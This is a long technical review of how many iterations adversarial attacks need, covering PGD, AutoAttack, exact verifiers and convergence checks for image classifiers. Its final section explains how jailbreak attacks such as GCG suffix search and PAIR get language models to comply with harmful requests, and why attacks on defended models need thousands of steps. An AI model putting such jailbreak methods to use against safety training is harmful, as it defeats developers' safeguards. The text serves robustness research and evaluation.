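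Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of Croce and Hein's 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss, on 37 with the CW loss, and on 35 with the DLR loss. In most of the cases where it did worse, fixed steps of 2ε worked best. On one such network, accuracy was 57.3% under PGD with those steps and 62.0% under Auto-PGD, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.6%. Croce and Hein suspect that these networks give poor gradients, and that such large steps help because they turn PGD into a kind of informed random search.

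Doldo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that plain, fixed-step PGD is often the stronger attack. They compared it with Auto-PGD on seven CIFAR networks, using cross-entropy and a budget of 500 iterations per image. Fixed-step PGD reduced accuracy more on five networks, by 0.2 points on one and by between 7 and 11.5 points on the other four. Auto-PGD reduced it more on the remaining two, by 0.5 and 1.2 points.

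One network appears in both studies, the CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, and both tested it at 8/255 with the same loss.

| Study | Fixed-step PGD, steps of ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 61.86% | 61.47% |
| Doldo and colleagues | 62.02% | 69.35% |

The PGD results agree to within 0.2 points, but the Auto-PGD results are almost eight points apart. The disagreement on this network therefore comes from how Auto-PGD performed in the later study, not from a stronger version of PGD. Since an attack result is only an upper bound on robustness, the higher figure isn't evidence against the lower one. The cause is unclear, but something may have gone wrong with Auto-PGD in the later study, and the same problem could explain its large deficits on the other three networks.

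Doldo and colleagues make one fair criticism of the original comparison. Croce and Hein gave PGD five runs of 100 iterations, even if a run had started cycling long before the end. A version that restarts as soon as it detects a cycle would make better use of the same 500 iterations.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, so that evaluators would not have to guess which loss or step size suits a particular defence:

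- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, in nine runs of 100 iterations, each aimed at a different wrong class.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine target classes and 100 iterations for each.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

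An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. An image that survives the first three has gone through 1,900 iterations before the fourth attack's queries begin.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published networks that use no randomness. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of those.

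One attack can succeed on a network where another fails. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 89 points worse than the best of the four attacks on at least one network. The largest shortfall was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the targeted loss.

A defence by Xiao and colleagues makes the network's output jump as the input changes. FAB found no adversarial examples against it, the two Auto-PGD attacks left 40.0% and 32.3% accuracy, and Square Attack left 20.4%. AutoAttack, which combines all four, left 18.5%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, so AutoAttack's standard result had also overstated this network's robustness. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not the strongest possible attack.

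### Restarts or longer runs?

Once PGD enters a cycle, it can find nothing new unless it restarts from a different point. Doldo and colleagues tested a version that restarts from a random point whenever it detects a cycle, up to a total of 500 iterations. On the four CIFAR networks where PGD typically cycled after 33 to 40 iterations, this allowed roughly a dozen runs per image, but accuracy was only 0.25 to 0.34 points lower than with a single run.

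In Croce and Hein's tests of the Carmon network, switching to a targeted loss lowered accuracy more than adding restarts did. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 61.74% accuracy after one run and 61.47% after five. Nine runs with the targeted DLR loss left 59.54%, nearly two points less. Each targeted run aimed at a different class, while random restarts mostly led the cross-entropy attack to the same results. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted runs beat five untargeted restarts for 35 of 36 networks. The targeted attack had almost twice as many iterations, which may explain some of its advantage.

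With enough restarts, plain PGD can sometimes match AutoAttack. AutoAttack was weaker than the original evaluation on only one network, by Qin and colleagues, who had reported 52.81% accuracy after 180 PGD restarts of 200 iterations each. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 52.84%, with far less computation.

Restarts matter most on loss surfaces where only a few starting points lead to a misclassification, as with logit squeezing on MNIST, where they lowered accuracy by another 34 points. If ten restarts have little effect, as Addepalli and colleagues reported, this kind of loss surface is less likely. But that result is not evidence against a fault that every run shares, such as a vanishing gradient.

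### Attacks transferred from another model

An attacker who cannot see inside a model may compute a perturbation on a similar one and hope that it also fools the target. Extra iterations can make such an attack weaker. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, computed perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels on an Inception-v3 classifier and tried them on Inception-v4.

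| Attack computed on Inception-v3 | Success on Inception-v3 | Success on Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.2% | 32.1% |
| Basic iterative method, ten steps | 100.0% | 27.5% |
| PGD, ten steps | 99.8% | 18.9% |
| Iterative method with momentum, ten steps | 100.0% | 54.3% |
| Yin and colleagues' method, ten steps | 100.0% | 60.7% |

Yin and colleagues compare this to overfitting. A longer attack adapts the perturbation to the details of the first network, and those details differ in the second. They report that success on Inception-v4 declined as they raised the number of iterations from one to 20, both for their own method and for two older ones. The momentum attack's success rate must have risen before it fell, though, because with a single iteration the attack should be the same as FGSM, which succeeded on only 32.1% of images.

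The effect also depends on the pair of networks. In the opposite direction, from Inception-v4 to Inception-v3, ten steps of the basic iterative method did better than one step of FGSM (43.8% against 39.4%). Still, if a transferred attack does no better with more steps, the perturbation may just have become too specific to the network it was computed on.

### Where the true answer is known

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, for some models, an attack will miss an existing adversarial example and report the input as safe with a probability as close to 100% as one likes. For example, if misclassified points fill one millionth of the allowed region, an attack that tries a million random points will miss them all about 37% of the time. Gradient attacks search far more efficiently, but their failure also proves robustness only under some assumption about where the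 misclassified points lie.

Exact verification removes the need for such assumptions. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes a method for networks built from linear operations, ReLUs and max pooling. The method first computes the lowest and highest input that each ReLU can receive under any allowed perturbation. If both are positive or both are negative, the ReLU is linear for all of these perturbations. Each remaining ReLU gets a binary variable that records whether it is on.

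Once all these variables have a value, the whole network is linear, and a standard solver can determine whether the region contains a misclassified point. Each uncertain ReLU can double the number of combinations, so the method depends on ruling out as many combinations as possible in advance. In one test on a small MNIST network, it averaged 3.5 seconds per image.

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to compute the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest, so the robust accuracy was 95.62%. Their verifier also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they examined. It could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs only because most of those ReLUs were always on or always off. If the verifier reaches its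 time limit on an image, that image's status remains unknown.

On the small MNIST network that Lee and Chandrakasan tested, PGD's estimate was about 2.6 points above the exact figure. For larger networks, a certified bound can at least put an upper limit on the error. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues had proved to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a perturbation bound of 0.3.

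| Evidence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain PGD, best of three step sizes | at most 95.21% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, five restarts | at most 94.58% |
| Square Attack alone | at most 93.97% |
| AutoAttack | at most 93.96% |
| Proof | at least 93.32% |

The true robust accuracy lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, with at most 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. Plain PGD's estimate was therefore only 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points too high, but PGD missed between 28% and 37% of the images on which the network could be fooled. The network classified 98.38% of the images correctly without an attack. PGD fooled it on 3.17% of the test set, while the true share is between 4.42% and 5.06%. An attack that uses no gradients succeeded on nearly all of the images known to be vulnerable.

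Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how far an attack's perturbations were from the shortest possible ones. They trained a tiny MNIST network with three layers of 24 neurons, and a second version with adversarial training. For ten images and nine wrong classes each, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, then used the verifier Reluplex to look for a shorter perturbation that caused the same misclassification. They repeated the search until the range of possible shortest distances was less than 0.001 wide. Many searches ran out of time, so the table covers only those that finished. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

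| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | Shortest average distance | Average improvement per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Errors of this size can change a robustness figure. For an image with the average ℓ∞ distances for the adversarially trained network, the smallest perturbation the attack finds has size 0.211, but one of size 0.193 exists. A test at ε = 0.2 would therefore wrongly count the image as robust.

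In many cases, the shortest perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. The attack had often started by moving away from the shortest perturbation, then settled at a worse local solution. Starting with a small step towards the shortest perturbation solved the problem, but random starting steps did not help much. An evaluator without a verifier doesn't know which direction that first step should take. An attack that did badly for one wrong class also tended to do badly for others on the same image, so trying several target classes may not help either.

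The same experiment confirmed that adversarial training works, at least on this small scale. In the 35 cases where Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training increased the average shortest ℓ∞ distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack alone would have given a factor of 4.3. It overestimated both networks' robustness by similar amounts, so the comparison between them was nearly right.

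Exact answers remain limited to small or specially structured networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports that most networks in use are still much larger and more complex than those researchers can fully verify. Faster verifiers handle larger networks by checking a simplified region that contains every output the real network could produce. If that region contains no wrong answer, the image is robust, but the real network may still be safe even if the region does contain one. Certified figures can therefore understate robustness and vary with the choice of verifier, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out.

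A proof also applies only to the calculation the verifier analysed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes MNIST networks with a hidden component that detects how the computer rounds its numbers. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit. Leading verifiers did not account for all the ways such networks can behave on real hardware. The researchers built these networks on purpose, so they do not show how often ordinary networks have the same problem.

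## How can an evaluator tell that an attack has run long enough?

An evaluator can prove that an attack has run long enough only if an exact verifier can handle the model. Evaluators can still rule out the common mistakes, and most of the checks take little time. Carlini and colleagues collected many of these checks in a checklist, which they warn is neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, which were among the strongest of the time, fail at least one.

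### Keep every success

An attack should count as successful if any of its iterations fools the model. PGD raises the loss overall, but a single step can overshoot and carry an adversarial image back into the correct class. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD implementations in the four most-used Python attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned only the last image, even if it failed to fool the model and an earlier one had succeeded.

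In a test on 100 images per defence, PGD found and then discarded an adversarial image in 23% of cases against k-winners-take-all, a defence by Xiao and colleagues that introduces jumps in a network's output. The share was 33% against a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, close to the 32% of images that the evaluation had counted as robust. When a defence is random, a single misclassification may be due to chance, so the evaluator should classify each saved image several more times before counting it as adversarial.

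Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, still check only the final step of their attack. They deliberately mislabel a few training images and then test whether a small perturbation restores the original label. The attack runs for 20 PGD steps and succeeds only if the final image gets that label. On an adversarially trained network with 1% mislabelled images, it succeeded on 91.10% of the mislabelled images whose false label the network had learned. Counting successes at earlier steps too could only raise this figure.

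Keeping every success also makes different iteration counts comparable, because the number of fooled images then never falls as a run continues. If the attack reports only its last step, new successes and lost ones may cancel out, so the number stays flat while the attack is still fooling new images.

### Plot success against iterations

Carlini and colleagues advise plotting attack success against the number of iterations, on at least a few inputs, until the curve levels off. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at a bound of 8/255, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations with a step size of 1, presumably one brightness level. They see little reason to stop at 100 iterations, since few realistic attackers could run 100 but not 1,000. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

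The curve shows when a run is too short or its steps are too small. Plotting the loss for a single image can show when the steps are too large. The attacker's objective should improve at nearly every iteration, and if it jumps back and forth, a smaller step may help.

Plotting iterations on a logarithmic scale makes slow progress easier to see. On a linear scale, a drop of six points over 90,000 iterations looks almost flat. On either scale, a flat curve can mean that the model is robust, or that the attack is stuck in a cycle or has no usable gradient.

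### Double the iterations

A simple numerical test is to double the number of iterations and check whether the attack succeeds more often. Carlini and colleagues say the success rate should not rise at all, but an evaluator may be tempted to accept a small increase.

The adversarially trained MNIST network in Qian and Wegman's experiment shows the danger. They measured its accuracy only at powers of ten. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the last column divides each drop in accuracy by 3.3 to give the average drop per doubling.

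| Iterations | Accuracy | Points lost | Points lost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 91.7% to 51.5% | 40.2 | 12.1 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 51.5% to 16.0% | 35.5 | 10.7 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 16.0% to 9.8% | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 9.8% to 7.6% | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Suppose the evaluator stops once doubling the number of iterations lowers accuracy by less than one point. At 10,000 iterations, doubling still lowers accuracy by about 1.9 points, so the attack continues. At 100,000, doubling would lower it by only about 0.7 points, so the evaluator stops and reports 9.8%. But the network's true robust accuracy is at least 2.2 points lower, so more than a fifth of the images counted in that 9.8% are not robust.

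A small sample makes this mistake more likely. With 100 test images, 0.7 points is less than one image, so even an evaluator who tolerates no change might miss it. Increasing the iterations tenfold is a better test here than doubling them, because it would reveal the whole 2.2 points on a large enough sample. From 1,000 iterations on, the network with a built-in distance guarantee passes the tenfold test easily.

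The test can also mislead early in a run. The adversarially trained network lost only 6.8 points in the first 100 iterations and another 40.2 in the next 900. An evaluator who compared 10 iterations with 20 might have seen almost no change.

### Compare many steps with one

An iterative attack should fool at least as many images as a single-step attack. If it doesn't, it has probably gotten stuck or has a bug.

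*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also argues that if a model is truly robust, switching to a stronger, iterative attack should not cause a large drop in accuracy. The networks it identifies as masking their gradients include two trained against single-step attacks at 16/255.

These two rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports 76.31% accuracy after one PGD step and 43.65% after 20, and counts this as a pass because the longer attack was stronger. Under the second rule, the 33-point gap would be suspicious. The gap may also mean little, because one PGD step usually covers only part of the allowed range. The comparison is more informative if the single step is as long as the bound, as in FGSM.

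### Raise the bound until the model fails

Accuracy should fall as the perturbation bound grows, and at a large enough bound no classifier can do better than chance. Carlini and colleagues note that an ℓ∞ bound of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. With no bound, the attack should succeed every time, because it can replace the image with one from another class.

This check can expose a weak attack that has passed the doubling test. In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network to represent images internally with only a few dimensions, without adversarial training. They attacked it with 20 PGD steps and with perturbations computed on an ordinary network.

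| Bound | Ordinary network, direct attack | Low-rank network, direct attack | Low-rank network, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| 10/255 | 21.8% | 78.1% | 47.5% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 77.0% | 28.0% |
| 20/255 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |

With a perturbation bound of 8/255, increasing the attack from seven steps to 20 lowered the low-rank network's accuracy only from 79.1% to 78.5%, so the attack seems to have converged. But making the bound two and a half times as large lowered accuracy by only another 1.9 points, which is hard to believe for a network that was not trained on adversarial examples.

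The ordinary network's result is suspicious too. It kept 31.0% accuracy at 8/255, while an iterative attack of the same length reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 network in Dong and colleagues' comparison to 0%. The attack on the ordinary network was therefore probably weak even without a defence to hinder it. An evaluator can quickly check for this weakness by running the same attack on an undefended model.

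### Try attacks that do not need the model's gradients

Against the low-rank network, the transferred attack did far better than the direct gradient attack, although direct attacks should do best because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. At a perturbation bound of 20/255, the transferred attack left 20.6% accuracy and the direct attack left 76.6%. Both attacks obeyed the same bound, so the network's true robust accuracy at that bound is at most 20.6%.

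Sanyal and colleagues included transferred attacks because they knew their method might mask gradients. But they used the results to argue that the low-rank network was still more robust than the ordinary one, and did not conclude that their direct attack had failed.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend gradient-free attacks, which either estimate gradients from the model's confidence scores or use only its final decisions. The evaluator should compare attacks image by image, since two attacks with similar averages may succeed on different images. If only a gradient-free attack succeeds on an image, the evaluator should explain why. Gradient-free attacks need many more queries, and they often fail against randomised models, so their failure there is weak evidence of robustness.

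Random search is the simplest gradient-free attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random points for each of about a hundred images. The pixel-reweighting paper used only 100 points per image, too few to reliably find a small region of adversarial examples.

That paper ran five checks based on the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, including the single-step comparison, larger bounds and a transferred attack. Its method passed them all, and the paper concludes that it does not obfuscate gradients. Passing the checks is not enough to establish this, and Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case. Popovic and colleagues found that Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds noise inside the network, showed none of the five signs but still failed once the attack averaged its gradients.

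*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four more defences that passed the checks even though earlier evaluations had overestimated their robustness. In these models, one term of the attack's loss dominates the gradient and steers the search in a poor direction. Checks for broken gradients don't detect this problem because the gradient isn't broken.

An evaluator can also test the attack on a model that is vulnerable by design, as Zhang and colleagues did before re-evaluating the multi-resolution ensemble.

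### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into six automatic indicators:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the faulty component in the backward pass |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the gradients |
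| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial image but ended on a harmless one | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten iterations produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more iterations or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a bound | Change the loss |

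The evaluator checks the gradients and the stability of the predictions on a few images before running the attack. The next three indicators use the results of the full run. If none of them explains why the attack still fails, the evaluator tries an attack without a bound on a few images.

The indicator for incomplete optimisation tracks the best loss so far, so it needs no second run. Its default settings suit only short runs, and longer runs need a longer window than the default ten iterations. If the loss improved at a steady rate throughout a run of n iterations, the last ten would account for 10/n of the improvement. Beyond 1,000 iterations, this is less than 1%, so the indicator does not trigger even though the attack has not slowed down.

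Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven published defences and repaired the attacks accordingly. For six of the defences, they used 100 images and the following problems appeared in the original attacks:

| Defence | Main problems | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 67% | 9% |
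| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | Incomplete optimisation | 48% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

The seventh, a detector of adversarial images, fell from 77% to 1%. The attacks on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one triggered no indicators. Pintor and colleagues had included these two cases as examples of sound evaluations.

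Only the result for the ensemble, which Tramèr and colleagues had already broken, comes from changing the iteration count alone. The original ten-step attack triggered the indicator for incomplete optimisation on every image. Increasing the attack to 100 steps reduced accuracy to zero, probably in part because the longer run could reach the edge of the allowed range.

Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose evaluations were already known to be wrong. Their experiment therefore shows that the indicators detect known kinds of fault, but not how often they would detect new ones.

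They also ran Auto-PGD on six newer, better-regarded models. For five of them, the attack without a bound failed on two to five of ten images, and for the sixth it failed on all ten. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, but they did not go on to find lower accuracies. An attack that fails far from the original image may still work well close to it, so this indicator is a reason to try another loss, but it does not measure how much an evaluation overstates robustness.

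### Count passes instead of iterations

Comparing attacks by number of iterations can be unfair, because an iteration of one attack may require several times as much computation as an iteration of another. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) therefore limited each of 102 attack implementations to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes together. For PGD, this is about 1,000 iterations.

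Each attack's optimality score measures how close its perturbations came to the smallest ones found by any of the tested attacks. The score compares two curves of robust accuracy against the perturbation bound, one for the attack and one for the best results of all attacks combined. A score of 100% means the two curves coincide, and 0% means the attack never succeeded within the range of the plot. The table gives some average results on CIFAR-10.

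| Attack (library) | Norm | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (AdvLib) | ℓ∞ | 1,000 | 990 | 282 s | 93.2% |
| Basic iterative method (Foolbox) | ℓ∞ | 999 | 989 | 692 s | 94.6% |
| Auto-PGD (original and AdvLib) | ℓ∞ | 775 | 755 | 712 s | 97.5% |
| Brendel & Bethge (Foolbox) | ℓ∞ | 806 | 135 | 139 s | 32% |
| DeepFool (ART) | ℓ2 | 269 | 1,341 | 318 s | 32.3% |

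DeepFool used about five backward passes for every forward pass, while the Brendel & Bethge attack used six forward passes for every backward one. Attacks that use the same number of passes can also differ in running time. PGD and the basic iterative method are almost the same attack, but one implementation took two and a half times as long as the other for the same number of passes.

An attack's implementation can affect its score more than the choice of attack does. Under an ℓ1 bound, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. By default, ART starts the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the budget before the search could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet under an ℓ∞ bound, AdvLib's Auto-PGD scored 97% and the original scored 39.1%. These two versions use different losses by default.

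These scores rank attacks at one budget and do not measure how strong each would become with more time. Cinà and colleagues consider 1,000 steps enough for convergence, but the Carlini–Wagner attack on the MNIST network needed far more. They had to fit that attack's whole search into 2,000 passes. The reference curve uses the smallest perturbations that these attacks found, so a score of 100% would not prove that smaller ones don't exist.

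### What 1,000 steps cost on ImageNet

The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so running 1,000 PGD iterations on each would take 50 million forward and 50 million backward passes. The training set has about 1.28 million images, so the full attack takes about as many passes as 39 epochs of training, which is a large part of the computation needed to train a model. Doldo and colleagues compare the attack to 100 epochs, but that overstates it, since 100 epochs would take 128 million passes in each direction.

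Doldo and colleagues used only 21 to 34 million iterations per model because they skipped images that the model already misclassified and stopped each attack when it succeeded. The PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans and ART does not check for success during a run, so it runs all 1,000 iterations even if the model misclassifies the image after three. Stopping when PGD enters a cycle avoids most of these iterations on many models.

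Researchers also save computation by testing fewer images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images for each model. At this sample size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing iteration counts on the same images is more precise, because each additional success is an image that the shorter attack missed. An evaluator can run a very long attack on a few hundred images to find where accuracy stops falling, and then use that number of iterations on the full test set.

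The same paper chose AutoAttack partly for its "automatic convergence checks". Evaluators who use AutoAttack still need the doubling test, because the checks in Auto-PGD, one of its component attacks, never extend a run beyond its preset number of iterations.

### What a paper should report

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to describe every attack with all its settings, above all the number of iterations. They prefer a short table of different, carefully adapted attacks to a long one of near-duplicates. Together with the problems that AttackBench uncovered, this suggests that a paper should state:

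- the threat model, including the norm and bound, and the model's accuracy without an attack;
- the loss, step size, number of iterations, starting points and restarts, and how the researchers chose them;
- the library and its version, and whether the attack keeps successes from earlier iterations;
- the number of forward and backward passes per image, including those for averaging gradients;
- the number of test images, with a curve of accuracy against iterations that continues well past the reported count.

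The main result should be the accuracy against the best attack on each image. Suppose two attacks each fool 40 of 100 images, but only 20 images are fooled by both. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool 60 images, so the correct figure is at most 40%.

Such figures may also come to matter legally. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and warns that certification based on flawed attacks may be invalid.

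Carlini and colleagues also want researchers to release their code and the exact model they tested, so that others can run longer or better attacks. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined a group of defences in 2018, re-implementing them took five times as long as attacking them.

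## How many optimisation steps do attacks on language models need?

One step of the standard attack on a language model takes more than 500 passes through the model, compared with two for a step of PGD on an image. Researchers usually run the language model attack for 500 steps. Step counts from image attacks are therefore a poor guide to how long an attack on text should run.

Most of these attacks are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse. Many keep the request and append a suffix, a short string that need not make sense to a human. An attack succeeds on a request if the model gives a harmful answer. Usually a second language model, the judge, decides whether an answer is harmful.

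Attacks on language models normally have no perturbation bound, because a user can type anything. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that researchers have no agreed definition of how hard a language model is to break. In practice, researchers call a model more robust if attacks break it less often or need more iterations, so a defence that only slows the search down counts as robust.

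### What one step costs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can change a token only by swapping it for another. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens allows over 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

Gradients still help the attack choose which tokens to swap. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient with respect to the embeddings gives a rough estimate of how each possible swap would change the loss. But the estimate is often wrong because a swap changes the embedding by a large amount, so the attack has to try out the promising swaps.

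Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one backward pass per step to produce a shortlist of token swaps. It then builds 512 candidate suffixes from the shortlist, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Over 500 steps, this adds up to 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes for a single request.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, gives a running time of 1.8 hours per request on an A100 graphics processor. At that speed, a benchmark of 100 requests would take one processor more than a week. Even so, *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) still uses the default settings of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step.

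### The same model at 2% and at 91%

In a thesis chapter, Robey plotted GCG's success rate against the number of steps on two open models, Vicuna and Llama-2. The success rate tends to rise as the attack runs longer, and after the full 500 steps it was 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2. In another chapter, with different requests and a different judge, 500 steps gave 56% on Vicuna and 2% on Llama-2.

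Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama-2 too, with half as many steps, and had far more success.

| Test of GCG on Llama-2 | Steps | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey, JailbreakBench requests | 500 | The final suffix works | 2% |
| Robey, AdvBench requests | 500 | The final suffix works | 51% |
| Beyer and colleagues, whitespace error | 250 | Any suffix along the way works | 63% |
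| Beyer and colleagues, error corrected | 250 | Any suffix along the way works | 91% |

Llama-2 begins every answer with an invisible whitespace token, which is easy to overlook when setting the attack's target answer. If the target answer omits it, the attack wastes effort on making the model leave it out. Correcting this error raised the success rate by 28 percentage points and cut the loss by more than half.

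An attack's success rate also depends on details other than the number of steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, Beyer and colleagues got success rates between 71% and 85% from five reasonable versions of the same 250-step attack. Leaving out the system message, the developer's standing instructions to the model, lowered the rate to 47%.

Some errors make attacks look too strong. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a paper on a testing toolbox from Beyer's group, reports that existing GCG code often accepts token sequences that no typed text can produce. A stricter filter caught such sequences in 94% of 3,000 runs, though they made up only about 2% of all candidates.

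Judging every suffix instead of only the last one has a similar drawback, because each extra answer is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, and these errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 250 harmless answers 92% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking successes by hand, especially in tests that judge many answers.

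However, the judge, Llama Guard, probably doesn't explain Robey's 2% success rate. In a trial, it missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human annotators identified. Even if it missed half of the successes on Llama-2, the true rate would be only about 4%. The choice of requests, the system message and the whitespace token are more likely causes, but the two chapters don't separate their effects.

### Defended models can need thousands of steps

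*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) avoids the trouble with judges by forbidding only the word "purple". It uses PPO and DPO, two common methods for training a model on preferences between answers, to train models never to write the word. It then uses GCG to find suffixes that make them write it anyway.

| Base model | No defence | PPO | DPO | DPO with adversarial training |
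|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100 steps | 200 | 500 | 2,300 |
| Llama-2-chat | 100 steps | 200 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

An evaluator using the default of 500 steps would have stopped long before the attacks on the two adversarially trained models finished. Most of these step counts are for the best suffix found, so a weaker suffix might have worked sooner.

As well as running for more steps, the attacks used longer suffixes, up from 20 tokens to 300 on Llama-IT and from 50 to 200 on Llama-2-chat, and some searches began from hand-written text. The number of steps doesn't always rise with the strength of the defence. On Vicuna, the attack used 1,000 steps against the DPO version and 500 against the adversarially trained one.

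Attacks that rewrite the whole prompt need far fewer steps. In PAIR, a second language model uses the target's refusal to write a new prompt. Robey ran it for up to 12 rounds against Vicuna and found it most likely to succeed in the first or second. With more than 50 rounds, PAIR did worse because the attacking model got stuck repeating itself.

One round of PAIR is not comparable with one step of GCG, because PAIR has to generate whole answers and each token takes a forward pass. Beyer and colleagues estimate that PAIR needs up to 60,000 passes per request, about a quarter of GCG's total, plus the judge's work. Counting steps alone would exaggerate the difference in computation, because GCG runs for 500 steps and each PAIR conversation usually lasts at most three rounds.

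### A lower loss does not always mean a jailbreak

GCG doesn't measure harm during the search. It tries to make the model begin its answer with a fixed target text, usually a phrase such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Its loss is:

L = −Σ log p(aᵢ | request, suffix, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the target text, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The loss falls as the target text becomes more likely.

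Unlike the Carlini–Wagner loss for image classifiers, this loss has no threshold that marks a success. A model can write the whole target text and then "recover" (Beyer and colleagues' term) by continuing with a safe answer. It can also comply in different words, so a suffix can work despite a high loss. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that the suffix with the lowest loss does not necessarily jailbreak the model, and that GCG often finds its best suffix early but still uses all its steps.

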